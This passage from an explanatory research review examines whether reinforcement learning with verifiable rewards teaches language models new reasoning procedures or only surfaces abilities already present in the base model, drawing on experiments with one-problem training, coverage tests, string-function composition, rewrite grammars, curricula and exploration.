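Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger one, had a different effect from RLVR. DeepSeek had distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B using solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat the base model at every number of attempts, whereas Oat-Zero-7B, an RLVR version of the same model, fell behind the base model as the number of attempts grew. The base model's size therefore can't be what held the RLVR version back, since a network of the same size learned to solve more problems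 from solutions it would not have written. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns and RLVR doesn't. However, they tested only one distilled model, and a stronger model's solutions provide much more information than a mark of 0 or 1.

### Checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning

The best-known sign that RLVR might create new reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base. During training, the model began to stop and reconsider its work much more often, and the word "wait" suddenly appeared. DeepSeek-AI called this an "aha moment".

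*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, tested on 500 questions from MATH before any reinforcement learning, sometimes included "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its answers. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but the answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. The phrases by themselves therefore don't show that a model has a useful habit of checking its work, which is what matters for the surfacing view.

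*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes a more direct test on 40 versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models, saved at different points in pretraining. Each model is given a chain of reasoning with a mistake in it, either from a stronger model or from its own earlier wrong answer, and has to recover. According to a later review of this research in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), the ability to self-correct emerges during pretraining. The review also mentions a report of self-verification emerging through RL in a model with about a trillion parameters. That report doesn't include how often the base model already checked its work, so it can't show whether RL created the habit or made an existing one more common.

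Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such habits affect what RL achieves. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

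The team used another language model to count four habits in the answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. As Qwen improved during training, it also checked and backtracked more, while Llama hardly developed either habit.

To test whether the habits Llama lacked explained the difference between the models, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display those habits, then repeated the RL. Llama now matched or outperformed Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution ended in a wrong answer. When the examples instead contained an empty chain of reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. The benefit therefore came from the habits in the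 examples, not from correct answers or extra length.

In the model that had learned all four habits, RL then made checking and backtracking more common and the other two less common. We would expect this on the surfacing view, since training strengthens whatever appears in successful answers and lets the rest fade. However, Llama first had to learn the habits from another model's examples, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a longer RL run could have produced them.

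Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text Qwen was trained on, which makes it hard to trace any of its behaviour to pretraining. The experiments in *Echo Chamber* (2025) avoid this problem by using models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-answer sets. RL amplified one of the styles in the mixture and largely eliminated the others. The models are tiny by current standards, but the experiments are the clearest case in which researchers could see both the pretraining data and which style in it RL amplified.

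### Training cannot reinforce what the model never samples

There is also a theoretical argument for the surfacing view. RLVR can only reward solutions the model itself produces, so it cannot discover a correct solution to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. Even with unlimited attempts, the trained model can't solve a problem that the base model could never solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues state this as a theorem.

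Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real language models. They compute token probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, so any text has some chance of appearing. Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this and use a practical version, in which a solution counts as out of reach if its probability is below a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000.

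It is hard to decide how many failed attempts should count as evidence that a model can't solve a problem. On a set of dice puzzles, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved none within four attempts, 48% within 1,024 and all of them within 8,192. After long additional RL training, it solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32. Someone who stopped at 1,024 attempts would have concluded that RL had taught the model to solve about half the puzzles when it previously couldn't. Even 8,192 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a puzzle, because they only rule out (with 95% confidence) a success rate above about 1 in 2,700. Researchers also disagree about what success after so many attempts shows about a model's ability.

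The practical version of the argument is sound when training uses only one problem. If all 1,024 rollouts in a step are wrong, the model gets no signal, so the next step is no more likely to succeed. With a success rate of 1 in 100 million, there is a 98% chance that 2,000 steps will pass without a correct rollout.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues also work out that ideal training on a single problem, if it changed the model as little as possible for a given gain in accuracy, would multiply the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. To raise accuracy on problem A from 5% to 60%, it would make each correct solution 12 times as likely and each wrong one 0.42 times as likely. The correct solutions would keep the same relative probabilities, and none of them would be new.

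But this ideal can't explain why coverage falls. If training adjusted each problem separately in this way, no problem's success rate could fall, and neither could pass@k. Problem B's success rate would never drop from 2% to zero. Real training is noisier than the ideal, which accounts for some of the losses. Another likely cause is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with A can damage its answers to B.

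Shared parameters can also help, and in that case the argument fails. Suppose a model has a single number s for its general skill, and solves a problem of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − s)). At s = 0, it solves a problem of difficulty 3 about 4.7% of the time and one of difficulty 10 about once in 22,000 attempts. Training only on the easier problem until s reaches 6 raises the model's success rate to 95% on that problem and to about 1 in 56 on the harder one, which it never practised. Ordinary RLVR on the harder problem would then work.

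Real models aren't that simple, because training on some problems changes their answers to others. In the *Echo Chamber* experiments, RL on the grade-school problems of GSM8K also raised scores on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on AIME. Training on a single problem is a more extreme example. The theory therefore can't rule out that practice on problems a model can sometimes solve enables it to solve others it couldn't solve before. The coverage evidence supports the surfacing view better, because it suggests that this has rarely happened in the models researchers have tested.

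### What a single problem can teach

The surfacing view explains one-problem training with the argument from Wang, Yang and colleagues that a single problem holds too little information to teach the mathematics in the tests. Repeating the problem adds no information about mathematics. In 2,000 steps on the wind-pressure problem, the verifier marks about two million rollouts, but it marks each one only by comparing it with the reference answer, 12.8. The only mathematical information from outside the model is a few lines of school algebra and that slightly wrong answer, so everything else in the rollouts comes from the model.

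A good objection to this argument is that a small amount of information can lead to a large amount of skill with enough practice. The rules of Go fit on a page, and programs given only the rules have learned to play better than any human.

A Go program that plays against itself keeps encountering new positions, while a model in one-problem training gets the same question every time. The wind pressure problem doesn't require the model to find a remainder or count divisors, yet its number theory score on MATH500 rose by more than 50 points. The training probably didn't build number theory procedures that the problem never required. It more likely strengthened general habits that help on almost any question, such as writing out each step, checking the result and finishing with a clear answer. The result of Gandhi and colleagues supports this explanation, because their examples helped Llama even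 when the answers were wrong.

The base models also have plenty of unused ability that such habits can bring out. In tests by Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5% of MATH500 problems on one attempt and 96.2% within 256 attempts. Some of those successes will be lucky guesses, but the gap is more than 60 points. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on one problem, and its accuracy reached 65.2%, well within what it could already do with repeated attempts.

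If the explanation is right, one-problem training should fail where the base model has little to draw on. It did fail on the SynLogic puzzles, where training Qwen2.5-7B on one puzzle didn't help but training it on the full set helped a great deal. We can't use the information argument to conclude that the model had the ability to solve these puzzles from the start, because a large and varied set of puzzles can teach a model much more than a single problem can.

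## The case that training builds new procedures from simpler skills

Most hard problems take several steps, and one wrong step usually spoils the answer. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 30% per step, a chain of eight steps succeeds about 0.007% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 43% of the time. Tripling the reliability of each step makes the chain 3⁸, or 6,561, times as likely to succeed.

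This arithmetic is the simplest argument for the building view. A base model with a 30% success rate on each of eight steps would most likely fail all of 1,024 attempts at the whole problem, so the problem would count as unsolved in a coverage test. Training that improved only the individual steps could let the model solve the whole problem nearly half the time. The training wouldn't need to reward any complete solution to the whole problem, because the model could practise the steps on shorter problems.

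Real reasoning is less regular than the formula. A model sometimes notices a mistake and corrects it, and one misreading at the start can ruin every later step. The steps also differ in difficulty. If a model gets each of seven steps right 99% of the time but the eighth only once in 10,000 attempts, more practice on the first seven will barely raise its chance of solving the whole problem.

### Practice on single steps

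Wang, Li and colleagues tested the argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented systems of symbols. In one, which imitates the rotors of an Enigma machine, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25. The model adds two settings position by position, wrapping from Z back to A, so A,C,Z plus B,B,C gives B,D,B. Each training problem contained one operation, and the test problems needed two to five in a row. The team trained six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, for 100 steps of GRPO.

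A test problem counted as beyond the original model if the model failed it in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was about 60%. The product of the success rates on the separate steps also predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

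Failing 128 attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Wang, Li and colleagues give the example of a five-step problem where a model has a 30% chance of getting each step right, and so a 0.24% chance of solving the whole problem. That model would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but it would have a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024. Many of the problems in the 22.6% may therefore have been within the original models' coverage by the standard that Yue and colleagues used.

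### Learning to combine known functions

A model that can do each step reliably also needs to be able to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate these two abilities. They wrote 25 short functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names so that a model couldn't guess what they did. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts each character in angle quotation marks, so func_15(func_16('aab')) is «a»«b».

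The team first taught all 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised training on the model's own correct answers. The model saw the functions' definitions when it generated those answers but not when it was trained on them, so it had to memorise what each function did. The team then used GRPO to train the model on problems that nested one function inside another. These problems used only some of the functions, and the test problems used the rest.

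After this training, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the model had practised on problems with two at most. With rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems, accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

Another copy of the model was trained only on single functions and reached about 90% accuracy on them. The chain formula predicts 81% on two functions and 73% on three, but the model scored below 25% on two and close to zero on three, so unreliable steps can't have been the main obstacle. In the experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues, practice on single steps was enough, perhaps because their models could already work through a series of operations in order.

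The model's wrong answers support this explanation. Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify its answers to three-function problems. Before the model practised nested problems, more than half of its answers ignored the nesting and over a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored it, and the most common error was a mistake within a single function.

The ability to combine steps also carried over to a different task. Yuan and colleagues took a model that had learned the basics of the arithmetic game Countdown through fine-tuning. RL on string functions alone, including nested ones, raised the share of three-number puzzles it solved from 17% to 35%. On four-number puzzles it reached about 6%, while the comparison models were close to zero. The string training helped only when the model already knew the basics of Countdown. A model that had the same string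 training but had never learned those basics failed completely.

On the harder string problems, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. With five nested functions, it rose from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where the base models caught up. But a growing lead doesn't prove that the original model could never catch up. If training raised a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the lead would grow from 1 point on one attempt to about 90 points at 1,024, then almost disappear by 50,000.

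### A model whose pretraining data is known

Llama's pretraining text presumably included a lot of program code with nested functions, so RL may have revived an ability the model already had. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid it by training a small model from scratch on data they generated.

The data comes from a rewrite grammar, a set of rules for replacing letters with strings. The grammar has 20 letters, each with one to three possible replacements of two to six letters, and no two replacements are the same. In one example, the rules include a → qs, q → nd and s → iq. A rule can be used forwards to expand a word or backwards to contract it. For pretraining, the researchers generated random sequences in which each step was one expansion or one contraction, so the data showed the rules in use but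 never included a step that applied two rules at once.

RL trained the model to contract a word to a single target letter, writing out every step. Given ndiq, for example, the model can contract nd to q, which gives qiq, then iq to s, which gives qs, and finally qs to a. To earn the reward, the model must start each step from the word the previous step produced and end with the target letter. The checker doesn't test whether the steps follow the rules.

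Answers were limited to 256 tokens. On the easiest of five levels, a solution that uses one rule at a time fits within this limit. On the second level it is one step too long, on the third two steps, and so on, so the model can finish these levels only by taking shortcuts. The training problems came from the first three levels. Before RL, the model solved the following shares of a separate set of test problems.

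| Attempts per problem | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50.00% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50.00% | 12.50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.50% | 62.50% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

Each level had only 16 problems, so one problem changes a level's score by about 6 points. The zero scores on the two hardest levels before RL are more informative, because they come from 32,768 failed attempts in total. The model's average success rate on those levels was therefore very probably below 1 in 10,000. After RL, it solved problems on both levels within 16 attempts.

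Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could classify every step the model wrote. At first, the successful answers consisted mostly of ordinary contractions, and RL made these more reliable. After about 5,000 training iterations, the model began to use more of what they call macros, single steps that combine several successive contractions, such as going from qiq straight to a. By about iteration 12,500, macros outnumbered ordinary contractions. Steps that made two independent contractions at once, such as ndiq to qs, became common later still.

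The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, it mostly reused macros from the stock of shortcuts it had built up. Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems also produced some valid shortcuts, but with that method the model stopped improving much earlier.

Whether macros appeared at all depended on pretraining. When the random sequences rarely contained several contractions in a row, RL never reliably produced macros. Raising the total number of contractions without making long runs of them more common barely helped. The model needed experience of simplifying a word over several steps as well as knowledge of the rules.

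### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

A macro in the grammar is a fixed string, so the model may simply have memorised the strings that earned rewards. To test this, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which is about a hundred times larger, to simplify Boolean circuits (sequences of logical operations such as AND and OR). They replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary symbols and fine-tuned the model to remove one operation at a time. They then ran GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

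Before RL, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that were one line too long, 20 of 40 that were two lines too long, 6 of 40 that were three lines too long and 4 of 40 that were four lines too long. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

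The team looked at four shortcuts in detail. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

| Shortcut | Did RL problems require it? | Correct uses, out of the circuits where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

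The fine-tuning examples included none of these shortcuts, and the variable names changed from one circuit to the next, so the model can't have memorised particular strings. The model also applied X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X, which training never required. That shortcut works like the two that training did require, because in all three a part with a fixed value drops out. It never used (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X, which works differently.

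Qwen3-4B's pretraining text almost certainly included all these laws, and the model may have recognised them despite the disguised names. But (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X is also a standard textbook law, and it never appeared, which would be odd if RL had only recovered textbook knowledge.

The token limit matters a lot in both experiments. With more tokens, the fine-tuned model could presumably have simplified many of the longer circuits one operation at a time. RL taught it a shorter way to reach those answers. This is good evidence that the model learned a new procedure, but weaker evidence that it can now solve problems it couldn't have solved before under any conditions.

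### Longer training on ordinary tasks

For more ordinary tasks, the best-known claim that RL expands what a model can solve comes from ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA project that trained a small model for much longer than usual. The project started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was already fine-tuned, rather than from a base model.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a companion report from NVIDIA, describes a training run on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run used about 16,000 hours of processor time on H100 chips. The team sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.2 to keep them varied, and kept the optional penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. This penalty grows as the model changes until it blocks further learning, so the team periodically replaced the reference copy with the current model. Average accuracy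 on a single attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whose eight members had also worked on ProRL, compared the coverage of the ProRL models with that of their starting model, using at least 1,024 attempts per problem. The starting model and the second version of the ProRL model both solved the same 2,388 problems. The ProRL model also solved 48 problems that the starting model did not, only nine of them in mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

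The logic puzzles show both effects. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, where linked points must have different colours, training raised accuracy on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the base model and the ProRL model both solved every puzzle. On three other types of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting puzzle, it scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the base model's 40% with 1,024. On some puzzles, prolonged training therefore produced gains that remained even with many attempts, but it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

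*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both views are right about different stages of training. RLVR first concentrates the model on solutions that already work, which can reduce coverage. If training continues, the model starts to explore less likely solutions, and coverage can grow. But longer training doesn't guarantee wider coverage. Wu, Xuan and colleagues saw the reverse order on AIME 2025 and Minerva Math, where coverage rose partway through training and ended below its starting level.

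### Building up from problems the model can solve

The choice of training problems may matter more than the length of training. With RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. A curriculum avoids this by starting with problems the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this approach can work for tasks that track a changing state over many steps, such as a running total on a clock face. Suppose a model gets a block of ten steps right half the time. A 200-step problem contains 20 such blocks, so the model would get them all right about once in a million attempts. RLVR on the full problem would almost never have a success to reward. On ten-step problems, half the attempts succeed, so the model can start learning immediately.

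The model then has to become accurate enough on each block for the combined solution to work. If there are L blocks and it fails on each with probability at most 1/(4L), its chance of failing somewhere is at most 1/4. With 20 blocks, its chance of failing on any given block can be no more than 1.25%. The algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues reaches that accuracy by training several models, each with a focus on the earlier models' mistakes, and combining their outputs by vote. The amount of training needed depends on how often the original model solves a short block, rather than on its tiny chance of solving the full problem.

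Ordinary maths problems don't meet the conditions of this proof. The proof requires that the current state contain everything the next step depends on, and that each step have a fixed correct result. The verifier must also be able to check the state at the end of any block, but in RLVR for mathematics it can usually check only the final answer.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a curriculum on competition maths with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of these, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

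Ordinary RLVR lowered the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Across the five models, the starting versions left a total of 538 test problems unsolved. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting versions had solved.

RL doesn't explain all of these gains, because the teacher's solutions also gave the models outside information. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions from a much stronger reasoning model, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without that training, solved 40.0% in the same experiment. If some answers hit the length limit or missed the required format, part of the improvement may have come from fixing those faults.

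### How much of the dispute is about the word "new"

Supporters of the surfacing view can accept most of these results and reply that the base model already had the simpler skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues agree, and their experiment shows that RL fails to produce macros when pretraining doesn't supply the right skills. But they argue that RL still has to combine these skills into a procedure.

In ordinary mathematics, the base model can often already produce the whole solution. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 grade-school problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL, when it always chose the most likely next token, and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved each one at least once.

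Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues call a skill new if it combines existing abilities to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. But researchers allow very different numbers of attempts before deciding that a model can't solve a problem. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model solves it half the time. Wang, Li and colleagues used 128 attempts. The base model has an 88% chance of failing all of them, so they would probably count solving the problem as a new capability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues used up to 8,192 attempts on maths problems. With that many, the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once, so they would count the problem as one that both models solve.

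The reply about ingredients needs a limit, because every answer is a sequence of tokens that the base model can produce. If having the parts were enough, no training could ever teach a model anything new. The grammar experiment shows why the assembly matters. During training, the software drew each token from the five that the model currently ranked as most likely, so every macro was within the model's reach when it first appeared. Even so, the original model found no solution to the hardest problems in 32,768 attempts, whereas earlier training had made the later solutions easier to find.

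If RLVR only surfaces existing solutions, a developer can estimate the best possible result before training by sampling the base model many times. That estimate may be too low if RLVR can build new procedures, and well-chosen problems could then keep extending what the model can solve. The grammar and string-function experiments are good evidence that RLVR can build new procedures when problems require them. The ProRL comparison suggests this is still uncommon in mathematics.

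### What the building view predicts for one-problem training

If new procedures develop only when training rewards them, training on one problem should produce very few. Llama learned to nest string functions by practising on nested functions, and the macros appeared where the harder problems required shortcuts. The wind-pressure problem doesn't require new procedures in the same way, because the base model that Wang, Yang and colleagues used could nearly solve it before training. If the building view is right, general habits such as careful calculation may therefore transfer from one problem to many others, but new combinations of skills should appear only if the training problem requires them.

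Better habits could double the score without any new procedure, because modest improvements in each step compound. Suppose every MATH500 problem took eight independent steps. The base model's score of 36.0% would then mean it got 88% of steps right, and its score of 73.6% after training on the circle problem would mean 96%. The real improvement per step would be smaller, because part of the gain came from learning to finish answers in a readable form.

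Training on the full set of SynLogic's logic puzzles helped, while training on a single puzzle didn't, which also fits this prediction. But this is weak evidence for the building view, because a model has very little to learn from a single puzzle it almost never solves, and that could also explain the result.

A better test would use one problem that the model can solve only occasionally, and only by combining skills in an unfamiliar way. Researchers could then measure coverage on other problems that need the same combination. The photon problem that Li and colleagues used is the closest example so far, because it draws on three sciences. But they reported accuracy, which could have risen through better habits alone.

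## Why exploration on one task could help on others

Both views of RLVR allow general habits to carry over from one problem to hundreds of others, but that doesn't explain how a million attempts at the same question could strengthen those habits, when the model could simply learn to repeat one answer. Wang and colleagues think exploration is a large part of the explanation. There are several ideas about why varied attempts would help, and the oldest comes from research on game-playing agents.

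### Exploration in classic reinforcement learning

If an agent trains and performs in the same environment, it only needs to explore enough to find the best behaviour there. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the agent needs to explore more if it will later face other environments from the same family.

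The simplest example is a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent starts in one corner and has to reach an adjacent corner, four moves away. It gets a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for each step that doesn't reach it. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The best training route crosses only five squares, so an agent that sticks to it learns little about the rest of the grid.

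The team compared two agents that learn a table of estimated values for each move in each square. The first usually makes the move with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The second favours moves it has rarely tried by adding a bonus of c√(log t / N) to each estimate, where t is the number of steps so far, N is how often it has tried that move in that square, and c sets the bonus's strength. Both agents quickly learned the best training route. Over 100 runs from the new corner, the first performed poorly and inconsistently, while the second reliably found the best route. What an agent learns about one square in a table doesn't change its estimates for other squares, so the second agent did better only because it had already practised in the squares that the test required.

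Jiang and colleagues then built a similar bonus into agents that use neural networks. They trained several estimators side by side and sent the agent towards situations where the estimators disagreed, since disagreement suggests that the agent still has something to learn. On Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels, the median score was almost three times that of an earlier agent of the same type. On Crafter, a survival game, changing only the exploration method of an existing agent raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. But agents using two older exploration methods that didn't separate lack of knowledge from randomness in the game did worse on Procgen than an agent without them.

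*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why exploration would help even on "unreachable" tasks, which involve places the agent could never have visited. The grid example doesn't explain this. In the paper's example, an agent has to walk to the centre of a cross. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting position and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour alone predicts the right move, so the agent can learn a rule such as "on blue, go down", which is useless on a new colour. If the agent wanders around first, it sees the same colour in places that call for different moves. It then has to learn from its position, which works on any background.

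Weltevrede and colleagues' method makes the agent take a random number of exploratory steps at the start of each episode and trains it only on what follows. In the cross, this clearly improved performance on new colours. On Procgen, it made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, appeared to improve performance in three and slightly reduced it in two. The researchers suspect that the exploration phase often failed to reach new kinds of situation.

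### What carries over to language models

For a language model, the text so far is the equivalent of a square on the grid. An attempt at the wind-pressure problem almost never turns into a question about divisors, so nearly all the test questions are unreachable from it. The grid explanation therefore can't account for the large gain in number theory. A weaker version might still apply, because solutions to different problems pass through similar situations, such as needing to isolate a variable or noticing that a result looks wrong. Varied attempts at one problem would give the model practice in more of these situations.

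The cross example is closer to one-problem training, which has the same weakness in an extreme form. A model that answered 12.8 to every question would earn full reward in training. Test scores above 70% show that this doesn't happen, probably because pretraining has already taught the model to respond to the question it is given. A game agent that starts from nothing would have to learn this through exploration.

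Exploration could still help a language model separate a useful habit from accidental details. If the model writes out the calculation in many different wordings and most of them succeed, the successful attempts have the calculation in common. This is only an analogy, because neither of the two papers tested language models and their agents had far less prior knowledge.

### Why a nearly solved problem still gives a signal

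Variety has a more direct benefit, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model solves the training problem in 99% of its attempts, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of containing at least one failure, which gives about 10 such groups among the 128 in each step.

| Accuracy on the training problem | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | Expected number among 128 groups |
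|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 127 |
| 90% | 57.0% | 73 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

The signal at 99% accuracy is weak. The absolute advantages in a group with one failure add up to 5.3, compared with 8 in an evenly split group. Since so few groups contain both successes and failures, a step at 99% accuracy gives only about 6% as much total absolute advantage as a step at 50%. But the signal can continue for a long time, since another 1,900 steps at 99% accuracy would include more than 19,000 failures.

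However, the continuing signal might only teach the model to avoid rare mistakes on the training problem, and we would still need to explain why that helps with other problems.

### What reward and entropy each contribute

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the entropy term pushes the model to try different ways of writing and solving the single training problem, while the reward term makes variations that lead to a wrong answer less likely. The model would then have a wider range of approaches that still reach the right answer, and some of these may be useful on other problems.

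To see what each term does, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the wind-pressure problem with different parts of the objective switched off.

| Terms in the training objective | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Reward only | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Entropy only | 63.4% | 8.8% |
| Reward and entropy | 75.6% | 17.1% |

The reward term matters most. The entropy term adds 3.8 points on MATH500, but that gain is too small to be sure of from this table alone. Each score is the highest the run reached on that test, and the run with no terms reached 39.8%, although the team usually reports 36.0% for the untrained model. So a 3.8-point gap can apparently arise without any learning.

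The score for entropy alone is surprising because the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right. But the gain came within about 20 steps, and with further training the model's output became random and its accuracy fell to zero. Brief entropy-only training also raised the MATH500 scores of two other models, from 51.0% to 57.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 40.8% to 47.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues suspect that this training mainly fixes the format of the answers. Results on harder tests support this explanation, since entropy alone hardly improved scores on AIME 2024 and slightly lowered them on AIME 2025 for all three models.

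The team could also make the attempts more varied by raising the sampling temperature, which was 0.6 in most of their runs. Adding the entropy term at that temperature raised the average score on the six tests by 2.3 points, and raising the temperature to 1.0 added another 0.8. But when the team tripled the weight of the entropy term in the full objective, the MATH500 score fell from 74.8% to 73.6%, and they warn that too large a weight can make training unstable.

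So extra exploration added only a few points, and most of the improvement came without it. Exploration could still be important, because even the reward-only run sampled its attempts at random. The experiments tested the effect of exploring more than usual, but included no run in which the model hardly explored at all.

The training problem may also need to allow varied solutions. Wang and colleagues trained the model on just the last step of the wind-pressure problem, finding the cube root of 2,048. The average on the six tests reached only 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem. They think the full problem works better because its several steps allow more varied solutions. But it also gives the model more reasoning to practise, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

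The conjecture is most useful for explaining the gains that came after the model had learned to solve the training problem. Around step 1,300, the model was writing longer solutions to that problem in different styles, as the conjecture would predict. But the reward can keep the final answer correct without keeping the reasoning coherent, and the model's later solutions earned full reward even when they were incoherent. Wang and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and leave a rigorous test to later work.

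### Exploration within one answer

So far, exploration has meant variety between separate attempts. A model can also explore within a single answer by trying something, checking it and trying again. Carnegie Mellon researchers Setlur and Kumar argue in a blog post that RL can discover new ways of reasoning when it teaches a model to chain these steps together.

The argument depends on checking an answer being easier than finding it. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right 20% of the time, and the model's check always accepts a right answer and catches a wrong one 80% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate from 20% to 0.2 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64²), or 41%, where 0.64 is the chance that an attempt is wrong and the check catches it. Longer chains of attempts and checks therefore earn more reward, so training makes them more common, and this can continue until the model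 regularly writes chains that the base model would hardly ever produce. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, trying again would not raise the success rate, and RL would not favour longer chains.

A habit learned on one problem could help on others if it doesn't depend on the details of that problem. For example, checking a result and starting again if it looks wrong is useful wherever the model is better at checking answers than at finding them. The experiment by Gandhi and colleagues supports part of this idea, because Llama learned much more from RL after it had picked up such habits from examples.

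But Setlur and Kumar don't expect this in every kind of training. They think RL mostly sharpens what the base model already does when answers are short (they give 8,192 tokens as a rough limit), the training data is narrow, and the reward is only 0 or 1. Training then keeps reinforcing the first answers that work. In their earlier work on 12,000 maths problems, RL with 0-or-1 rewards rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. RL with rewards for progress within an answer solved many more of them.

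Training on one problem meets all three conditions. The data is very narrow, the reward is 0 or 1, and Wang and colleagues limited answers to 3,072 tokens. If Setlur and Kumar are right, the gains should come mostly from sharpening. The model does use more words about rechecking late in training, but this is at most weak evidence of chaining.

### Whether the amount of exploration matters or the selection

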